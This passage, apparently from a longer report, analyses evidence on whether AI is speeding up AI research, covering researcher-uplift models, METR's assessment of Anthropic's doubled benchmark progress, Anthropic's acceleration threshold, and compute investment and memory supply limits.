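2. Research output depends on code and on other work, such as thinking, planning and communicating. In the Cobb–Douglas form, output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5.
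3. Researchers now produce eight times as much code, and AI doesn't help them with anything else.
4. Output has therefore risen to 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83 times its old level.

The third step is deliberately pessimistic. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2.

The choice of elasticity of substitution hardly matters in the second step here, although it made an enormous difference in the models of the whole economy.

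| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The reason is that the amount of code is already known. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would cut coding to only 17 per cent of their day and spend the saved hours on that other work. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they would have to code 23 times as fast. If the elasticity is 2, they would spend most of their day coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. A lower elasticity therefore makes extra code less useful but implies a larger coding speed-up. These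 two effects almost cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The first step affects the uplift estimate more than the elasticity does. If researchers used to spend a third of their time on coding, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2, and if they spent a quarter, 1.7. One half is roughly the median of the values people suggested when Kwa asked what was reasonable, and Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

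### Whether the extra code is worth as much

The argument assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line was before 2025. In the simple version, uplift drops below 2 if the eightfold increase in code represents less than a fourfold increase in useful code, because 4^0.5 = 2.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central value of 1.83 reduces an eightfold increase in lines to 4.4-fold, and the version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

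Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than that. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later increase should come from more work.

But the extra work may not all be useful. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for things they would never have written by hand. METR staff have built a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as handwritten code and half of it is worthless, the amount of useful code rises only 2.7-fold and uplift is about 1.6. People may also spend more time coding simply because it has become more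 fun, whereas Kwa's model assumes that they divide their time to produce the most research.

Anthropic has some evidence on the quality of Claude's code. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to a Claude model that judged coding sessions. Many of the company's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. But code that works can still contribute nothing to research, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

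Epoch AI tried to measure the work behind code rather than its length by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change in the public Codex repository without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimate for one contributor's changes exceeded 24 hours. Some contributors must therefore be working faster than an unaided engineer could, unless the estimates are too high or the changes include work from earlier days. The estimates still measure effort saved, and a change that would take 30 hours by hand may not be worth that much of an engineer's time.

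### More code than finished software

Researchers outside the AI companies can check whether more code leads to more finished software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that follows software through the stages of production. AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases, the finished versions that developers publish.

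Some gap is to be expected, because if coding is half the job, a tenfold increase in code yields only 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times the output under Kwa's simple formula. Developers might also be putting more into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain.

Finished research doesn't seem to have surged either. *Where is the acceleration of science?* also cites Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham's observation that, at least in economics, the number of new papers on the websites where researchers share them hasn't jumped. A paper can take years to finish, so part of the effect may not have shown up yet.

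AI research differs from both cases because its finished product is a better algorithm. A research team may gain more from extra code than a software company does, because much of its code exists only to test an idea and nobody has to maintain or sell it. It may also gain less if experiments must wait for chips. But the study by Demirer and colleagues shows that the amount of code can rise greatly while the amount of finished software rises much less.

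### What people mean by "four times as productive"

Staff surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but the answers depend on what respondents compare. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain. It could mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which is called researcher uplift. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less because each added person contributes less. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

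The last meaning can give a much higher number than the first because AI changes which work people do. Suppose AI cuts a researcher's ten hours of important work to five. The researcher then spends an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand but is only as useful as two hours of important work. All of this would have taken 30 hours without AI instead of six, a fivefold difference. But the six hours produced only as much value as 12 hours of important work without AI, so researcher uplift is 2.

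In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so Claude didn't save four years of staff time. The poll tried to exclude such cases by asking only about projects that staff would have pursued regardless.

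Respondents can still misjudge their own speed. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's estimate from fourfold to about 2.7-fold. But the error may be different for Anthropic's staff, because they have more experience with AI and use much better models.

Redwood Research itself guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift at Anthropic is about 1.55. It suggests polling people who understand the different definitions and have thought about them, even if they are not a representative sample.

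In May 2026, METR (2026) published a larger and more detailed survey of technical workers. It asked in three ways how much more value people produced because they had AI tools, rather than asking only about speed. It also asked how they divided their time and how much money they would want for giving the tools up. According to Kwa, respondents reported an average gain of about twofold. This is half the gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the respondents had a wide range of jobs, and most people outside Anthropic had no access to Mythos Preview in March.

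Polls can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey gave little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

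### How much uplift speeds up progress

Even a correct figure for researcher uplift would overstate the speed-up of AI progress, because research also needs chips. Redwood Research guesses that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to uplift^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. It also assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Under these assumptions, a fourfold uplift with the same amount of compute would make algorithmic progress 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole about 1.8 times as fast.

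| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic progress | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Median in Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.1 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |

All three estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in its August 2026 risk report, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI has made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. But the exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. Redwood Research finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and at 0.7 the fourfold uplift would be enough to double the pace of AI progress.

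Anthropic appears to believe the exponent is much lower. When it released Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly a 40-fold uplift if the poll is taken at face value. In Redwood Research's formula, that would require an exponent of about 0.25. Redwood Research is sceptical and puts the necessary uplift at a little over fivefold. The two disagree about how much a shortage of experimental compute limits progress. If Anthropic is right, even very productive AI researchers would add little without more chips, and the software loop would be weak.

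Self-sustaining acceleration depends more on the growth of uplift than on its level. If AI doubles researchers' speed and then stops improving their work, progress speeds up once but does not keep accelerating. METR began to address this by asking survey respondents to estimate the value of AI tools in March 2025, March 2026 and March 2027, although the 2025 estimates rely on memory and the 2027 estimates are forecasts.

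AI companies have better evidence internally. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

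## The measured pace of model improvement

If AI speeds up research, a company's models should improve faster than before. Benchmark scores can show this without relying on how productive staff feel. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's internal scores and interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only tasks with clear goals and gradable results.

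### What METR could examine

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

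*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models and the dates when most of its employees could first use them. These dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it could not check their scores independently. METR decided its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests and remove non-public information before publication.

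### How a slope becomes a speed-up

METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Steady progress on such an index appears as a straight line. The speed-up is the slope after October 2025 divided by the slope before.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), in which a pseudonymous reader reworks METR's graph, puts the newer slope for Anthropic's models at about 29 points a year. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, which implies an earlier slope of about 29 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 15 points a year.

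If 5 points still correspond to about one doubling of the task time horizon, on Anthropic's version of the index as well as Epoch AI's, a gain of 15 points a year would mean three doublings, making the horizon 8 times longer. A gain of 29 points would mean almost six doublings, making it about 56 times longer. A seemingly small change in slope can therefore make a large difference to what models can do a year later.

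| METR's estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, with unpublished evidence | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the scale, because METR has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed to turn benchmark results into points. If it assumes a larger gap in difficulty between the hardest tasks and the rest, the newest models get more points for solving them, which makes the recent slope steeper and the speed-up larger. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out a speed-up much smaller than 1.9.

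METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or other developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would make the comparison misleading. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR considered two biases that could make its estimate too high. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to the benchmarks, and its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

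### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Faster growth in training compute would also steepen the slope, even if researchers found better algorithms no faster than before. METR had Anthropic's training compute data and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Compute still accounts for part of Anthropic's progress, as it did before the acceleration.

The other causes are harder to separate. METR thinks that causes besides AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but it attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration still present in October 2026 to AI, an estimate it calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured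 a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published report.

If AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling, its own contribution is less than twofold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and as a result they moved their forecasts of full research automation earlier. Splitting the doubling into two multiplied factors gives a similar figure, with AI contributing 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15.

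This part of the assessment depends most on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR's public report includes the AECI results but not METR's main reasons for the 80 per cent estimate. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but defended the redactions as commercially necessary. METR had no financial stake in a high estimate, which gives its judgement some weight, but other researchers cannot test whether they would have reached the same estimate.

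### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the abilities of its models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the automation of research caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

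The choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes a different wording, which compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". This excludes the effect of hiring and other non-AI factors, so METR's central estimates would give a speed-up of about 1.7 rather than 2. Under the wording Cotra describes, all causes count towards the doubling as long as automation plausibly explains it. But that wording uses the fastest earlier period as the baseline, and METR suspects that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was slow. If the baseline were 18 points a year instead of 15, a slope of 29 would be a speed-up of only 1.6.

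*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes using Epoch AI's index for such thresholds and fixing the baseline period in advance. If a company always compared this year with last year, progress could speed up by 30 per cent every year without the ratio ever reaching two. After five years, progress would be 3.7 times as fast as at the start (1.3^5).

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 gave the speed-up of its research as less than twofold, but METR also read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less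 than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had said in its US filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

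METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so benchmark scores alone can't show which of them is right.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra also calculates how much faster AI must make researchers to double overall progress, and arrives at about tenfold.

Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, any speed-up has to come entirely from algorithms. Suppose that algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress and compute for one third. For the total pace to double from 1 to 2 while compute still contributes 1/3, the contribution of algorithms must rise from 2/3 to 5/3, so algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. If the two used to contribute equally, it has to be 3 times as fast. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but goes on to use a range of 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share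 of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas form and assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important. Under these assumptions, making researchers four times as fast only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires an uplift in researchers' speed of 4 to 9 times.

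Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, hiring and additional chips were enough to keep progress steady. At the higher speed, researchers use up easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. In Jones's model with β = 0.5, a company whose efficiency used to triple every year needs an uplift of 6.3 to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. To maintain that speed, it needs an uplift of 9.4 after three months and 14 after six. Cotra settles on an uplift of about ten, but accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

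The starting uplift changes a great deal if one of the assumptions is wrong. Each row of this table changes one assumption from the first row and leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles progress, algorithms supplied two thirds of it, and the labour exponent is 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Algorithms supplied half of progress | 3.0 | 9.0 |
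| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| AI makes progress 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| The labour exponent is 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| The labour exponent is 0.3 | 2.5 | 21 |

If compute and labour are poor substitutes, even an unlimited uplift in researchers' speed might not explain the acceleration. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal shares of research costs, infinitely fast researchers could only double research effort, which is too little to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. Either labour can replace compute more easily than this, or something other than faster research caused part of the acceleration.

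Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the equivalent of a tenfold uplift. The tenfold figure roughly agrees with informal staff polls, which averaged about 12-fold, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence because people answered with little thought. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that the uplift was about 2.5-fold, which would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

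Anthropic's staff had better models by October, so uplift may have risen since, but it would have had to quadruple within months to close the gap. Kwa's method may also miss much of what AI does, or METR may attribute too much of the acceleration to AI. Cotra's tenfold figure is inferred from the speed-up, so it isn't separate evidence that AI caused it.

### One large model or a steeper trend

Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, scored far above its predecessors. One exceptional model can raise the slope of a fitted line even if progress before and after it is no faster than usual. The following example shows three kinds of change from an assumed old pace of 15 points a year.

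| What changes | Gain after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 7 points, then the old pace | 14.5 | 22 | 37 |
| A permanent rise to 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| A rise to 24.3 points a year, which then doubles annually | 14.5 | 35 | 105 |

After six months, all three look the same. After a year, they differ by several points, a difference that can still be hard to detect with only a few models and uncertain scores.

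Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results for Anthropic's public models alone. It doesn't explain the results for the newer internal models, which kept improving faster than the old pace after the jump. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 in a report published with one of its Haiku models, and adding recent internal releases raised the estimate to 1.9. METR also considers a lasting change more plausible because of the unreleased models.

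A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. The figure rises to 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview, which gives them time to use it in research. These are rough fits to a few points, but both are below METR's main estimate and include a lasting speed-up.

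The measured slope also depends on which models are included. Without the Mythos models, dprkay finds a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Smaller models can't gain on larger ones at that rate for long, because they would soon overtake the larger ones. Part of the steep slope may come from training the smaller models on Mythos output, which would help them catch up once but would not keep increasing their rate of improvement.

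METR's finding on compute does not fully settle the question, because Anthropic's training compute could grow at the same average rate as before while one model received an unusually large share. The published report doesn't include enough data to compare individual training runs.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Epoch AI's public index tracks the progress of the best available models across the industry. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above this trend and five points higher than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier pace, a five-point rise would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record within about a week. The new scores are consistent with an acceleration, but two models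 are too few to establish one.

Another possible explanation for METR's result is an earlier acceleration. The top score on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the writer still adds to, nostalgebraist (2024) attributes this change to OpenAI's models and says Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. The public scores also show Anthropic's later speedup, which is about as large as the 2024 one.

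On this reading, each company sped up once, and the pace of the best models did not double twice. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. AI agents in 2024 were not good enough to explain a doubling, so a new training method can produce a speed-up of this size without much help from AI. OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after its speed-up, and Anthropic's could do the same.

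METR partly agrees, because it gives non-AI factors a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then. METR attributes it mostly to AI, but nobody outside can check the reasons, and Anthropic is only one company. Similar internal data from OpenAI and Google could help. If AI assistance is the main cause, their progress should also have accelerated during 2026 as their agents improved, even though they adopted reasoning models earlier.

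### Tasks with clear answers

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a program or person can mark as right or wrong. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that relying on such tasks makes AI look much more capable than it is in everyday research. Naam compared task time horizons estimated from index scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed.

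Progress could be speeding up even if horizons are shorter on real tasks than on benchmarks. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than the benchmarks suggest, the horizon would be shorter but would still double just as often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses this argument to support measuring rates with benchmarks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the benchmarks predicted. If that is typical, part of the faster progress on benchmarks does not carry over to research.

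Naam's comparison includes no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so Anthropic's models may do better on real tasks than OpenAI's or Google's. Some tasks in the internal data may also have been impossible, which would make the models' horizons look too short. METR warns that AECI may not reflect progress on less clearly defined work. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on its own, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work.

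### Whether the speed will keep rising

METR's main estimate compares two slopes, so it shows that progress sped up but not that it is still speeding up. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times its earlier speed for much of 2026 and rose to 2 times only recently. Steeper and steeper slopes would mean that progress is still speeding up, but the error in each score is large enough to produce that pattern by chance.

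Model improvement could also speed up because of more hiring or investment. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if better models increase research effort enough to produce still faster progress on the same chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this loop into three links and asks what the assessment shows about each.

- Better models add research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in the useful work that AI does.
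- More labour adds to total research effort. Progress about doubled although growth in compute did not accelerate, which counts against the view that experimental compute already prevents any large speed-up. A shortage could still appear later.
- More research effort improves models. Part of the speed-up came from easier progress rather than more effort, for instance through reinforcement learning. This makes the link look slightly stronger.

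Davidson concludes that the feedback loop is more likely to accelerate than he had thought, but it "still could go either way". The evidence for the first two links depends on METR being right about AI's role. If another factor caused most of the speed-up, the same evidence would instead suggest that the third link is stronger.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Even if METR is right about the next year, a limit on experimental compute could become important once AI supplies much more labour, because the speed-up so far has involved only a limited increase in labour.

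The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index, allows a rough check. Over 29 points, research would have to become 1.15^29 ≈ 58 times as productive to meet it. If Cotra's tenfold researcher uplift is correct, all of it arose during the past year, and research as a whole became ten times as productive, the gain would be only about 8 per cent per point. If half the effect depends on experimental compute, as Cotra assumes, research would have become about 3.2 times as productive, a gain of about 4 per cent per point.

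Both figures are well below 15 per cent, so Anthropic's pace could double even with a feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. The calculation treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to one on Epoch AI's and averages over a whole year. If most of the uplift came from the latest few models, the recent gain per point could be much closer to the threshold.

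## Economic data on investment, chip supply and innovation

AI companies can sell access to their models and use the revenue to buy more chips, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do it alone. If this investment loop is already accelerating, computing power should be growing faster each year, and customer payments should cover most of its cost.

### Growth in computing power

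Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes a surge in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, when the capacity added each quarter grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If this continues, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

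Computing power is growing very quickly, but its growth rate has fallen since 2023. An accelerating feedback loop would raise that rate. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run has grown faster than the chips' raw computing capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the 4.6-fold increase with a 2.6-fold rise in raw capacity, so each unit of raw capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This helps a company that wants more AI researchers, but probably does less for one that needs more training experiments.

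The leading AI companies have also expanded faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. This difference can't last long. If a company starts with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it will need the entire supply in about five years.

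### The revenue growth that the loop needs

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd likes revenue as a measure of AI progress because it is harder to game than a benchmark.

However, combined revenue growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Suppose one company earns $1 billion and grows tenfold a year, while another earns $9 billion and grows threefold. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd describes a similar pattern, with Anthropic growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

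OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Growth then seems to have stalled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, 2026) puts the run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

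Spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Revenue has to grow as fast as this spending for customers to keep paying the same share of it. The following table starts with a company that earns $40 billion a year, spends all of it on compute and increases this spending fourfold every year.

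| Yearly revenue growth | Revenue after two years | Compute spending after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | $640 billion | $640 billion | none |
| 3-fold | $360 billion | $640 billion | $280 billion |
| 2-fold | $160 billion | $640 billion | $480 billion |

A company whose revenue triples every year would be one of the fastest-growing of its size in history, and it would still have to raise $280 billion from investors in the second year. Even fourfold revenue growth could not continue for long, because after four years the company would need more than $10 trillion a year, about 30 per cent of today's US economy. Long before then, its models would have to be useful enough across the economy for customers to afford such sums.

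### How much investors pay

Anthropic's customers now cover a large part of its costs. Its second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, according to Lipschultz and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, which is somewhat more than it spent on compute in the following quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that Anthropic also made its first profit. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so its customers covered about 48 per cent of its costs.

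Future expansion depends even more on investors. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was below $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with these plans. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.

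If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent interest on most of that $30 billion and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't cover, partly because they get that money back last. Google supports the loans for the data centres in a similar way.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power. Investors provided much of this money before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026, so spending in the feedback loop can exceed what customers pay. But companies that profit from the expansion also carry part of its risk. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Broadcom could lose sales and owe money to Anthropic's lenders at the same time.

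Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build many of the data centres that AI companies rent. Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their everyday business was growing by 23 per cent. It expected spending to exceed this cash around the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened in the second quarter.

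If both trends continued from the point where the lines crossed, the five companies would need outside money for 28 per cent of their spending after one year and 48 per cent after two. They are already borrowing more, issuing shares and leasing equipment, according to FactSet (2026). They remain profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over several years. Much of their cash comes from advertising, online shopping and older software, so even the spending they fund themselves isn't paid for entirely by AI customers.

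The data clearly show money flowing into chips, but not yet a loop in which AI revenue alone pays for the next expansion, except perhaps at Anthropic.

### Memory, electricity and local opposition

More money speeds up AI only if it buys more computing power. In May, Sevilla (2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*) estimated that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. According to Todd, the price of computing power used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, but rose by 30 per cent within four months in early 2026. A company that quadruples its budget gets 5.7 times as much computing power if the price falls by 30 per cent, but only 3.1 times as much if it rises by 30 per cent.

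Memory is one of the tightest limits. AI chips need fast memory to supply them with data, and this memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent by May 2026. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that price increases for data-centre components and software have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

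Chip manufacturers are expanding, but slowly by the standards of AI companies. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years.

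The shortage probably limits experiments and sales to customers before it limits the number of AI agents doing research. Epoch AI calculates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on leading models at once. Even 1 per cent of the lower figure is 330,000 agents, far more than the research staff of any AI company.

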